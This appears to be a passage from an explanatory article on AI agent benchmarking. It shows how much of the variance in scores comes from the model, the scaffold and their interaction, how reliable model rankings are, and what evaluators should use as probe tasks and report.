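For North in the plain scaffold, the interaction effect is 64 − 59 − 59 + 58, or 4 points. The squared effects, summed over all six scores, are 6 for the models, 28 for the scaffolds and 304 for the interaction. These are about 2, 8 and 90 percent of the total.

If the evaluator adds a much weaker model, West, which scores 23, 19 and 24 in the three scaffolds, the models' share rises to 88 percent, while the scaffolds' share falls to 1 percent and the interaction's to 10 percent. But the choice between North and South depends on the scaffold just as much as before.

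*ShellBench* illustrates the same problem. Koc and colleagues calculated the first two rows of the table below, and the last row follows from their published scores.

| Models included | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Interaction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 11 that ran in every scaffold | 95.7 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Top five | 65.6 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| Top three | 2 | 55 | 43 |

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scaffold had little effect on performance. That is a fair summary when choosing among all 11 models, whose averages range from 19 to 63 percent, but among the top three, the scaffold matters much more than the model.

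A small difference between models can also make the scaffold look unusually important. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on 100 coding tasks, the variance in scores between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models, and that the ranking reversed in six of nine comparisons. But the variance between models was only 2.37, a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. According to research that Liu and Han cite, repeated runs of one unchanged set-up can vary that much on the full 500-task benchmark. The high ratio therefore reflects the similarity of the models as much as the effect of the scaffolds.

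If each model runs only once in each scaffold, the measured interaction between model and scaffold also includes random variation between runs. *MedicalHarness* separates the two by repeating every combination and treating this variation as a fourth source of variance. A study that covers many benchmarks must also adjust for differences in their difficulty. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, differences between benchmarks accounted for 75 percent of the variance in scores, so the analysis gave each benchmark its own baseline before comparing models and scaffolds.

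### How many scaffolds are enough

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, uses these variances to estimate whether a ranking would hold up under different conditions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies it to agent benchmarks. In simplified form,

reliability of model ranking = V / (V + I / number of scaffolds + noise from tasks and runs)

where V is the variance between models and I is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds. A value of 1 means that the ranking would stay the same with other scaffolds and tasks of the same kind. Suppose V is 4, I is 6, and there are so many tasks that the noise is negligible. The reliability is 0.40 with one scaffold, 0.67 with three and 0.80 with six. Adding still more tasks to the test with one scaffold wouldn't help, because 0.40 is already its limit.

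*Agent Evaluation Reliability* found the same pattern in nine existing benchmarks. They ranked complete systems (particular models in particular scaffolds) with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to buy even if it is a poor guide to which model is better.

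These estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks and estimated a reliability of 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be useless or fairly good.

### Probe tasks and failure counts

Probe tasks, like VideoGameBench's practice games, test only the interface. The evaluator can give an agent the solution and ask the agent to enter it, for example by making a specified edit to a file or setting a named menu to a given value. Similarly, the evaluator can ask a child to enter 7/8 in the fraction box.

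It is better to use the probe result to find the fault, fix it and run the real tasks again than to correct the main score with it. If an agent completes 48 percent of real tasks and 80 percent of probes, dividing the first figure by the second gives a corrected score of 60 percent. This assumes that interface trouble reduces success by the same proportion on the real tasks as on the probes, much as Sea Hero Quest's formula assumes for training. The proportions may differ, because an agent might recover from a slip on a long task, or make more slips when it also has to solve a problem.

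A scaffold can also take over the mechanical work so that the test depends on one decision. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a version of ComtradeBench in which the scaffold handled the pages of records and wrote the final file, leaving the model to decide whether to retry or skip a failed request. The models never chose to skip in 120 attempts, so the test couldn't compare how well they made that decision. The researchers recommend first running simple scripts, such as one that always retries and one that always skips, to check that the choice affects the score.

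Counting interface errors in the logs is easier than writing probes, but agents often recover from these errors, as GPT-5.4 did from most of its malformed tool calls. Yao and colleagues had a language model classify errors in 5,600 runs, and its classifications agreed well with those of two people who checked 100 of the logs. Of the 694 runs with faulty tool calls, 197 (28 percent) earned full marks, compared with 25 percent of all runs, so a faulty tool call did not predict failure in this sample. By contrast, only 24 of the 948 runs with errors in checking the work earned full marks. Evaluators should therefore keep separate counts of interface errors that the agent repaired and those that ended the task.

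Scoring parts of a task separately can also show where agents fail, which an overall pass rate doesn't. In *ShellBench*'s restaurant task, agents picked the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152 times. In 331 attempts, they failed only because they hadn't named the files they used. The user had asked for those files, so the omission was a real failure, but it isn't evidence of how well agents choose restaurants. GPT-6.1 Sol failed for this reason alone in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw.

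When Koc and colleagues rescored all the tasks without the rules on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, Codex moved from fourth to first among the five scaffolds. The top four had originally scored within 0.2 points of one another, so a small change in the rules was enough to reorder them.

### What evaluators should report

At a minimum, readers need to know which scaffold produced a score. *The Double Measurement Confound* adds that evaluators should state which decisions the scaffold made and which it left to the model. If the scaffold made a decision that the test claims to measure, evaluators can let the model make that decision instead or report the result as the whole system's performance.

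Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which is a fairly cheap way to discover that a result is fragile. Liu and Han also recommend repeating the original set-up and reporting the difference between scaffolds alongside the difference between runs. They estimate that a test with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points between two scaffolds only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. Even the larger test would usually miss the 2.4-point gain over Claude Code that one company uses to advertise a scaffold.
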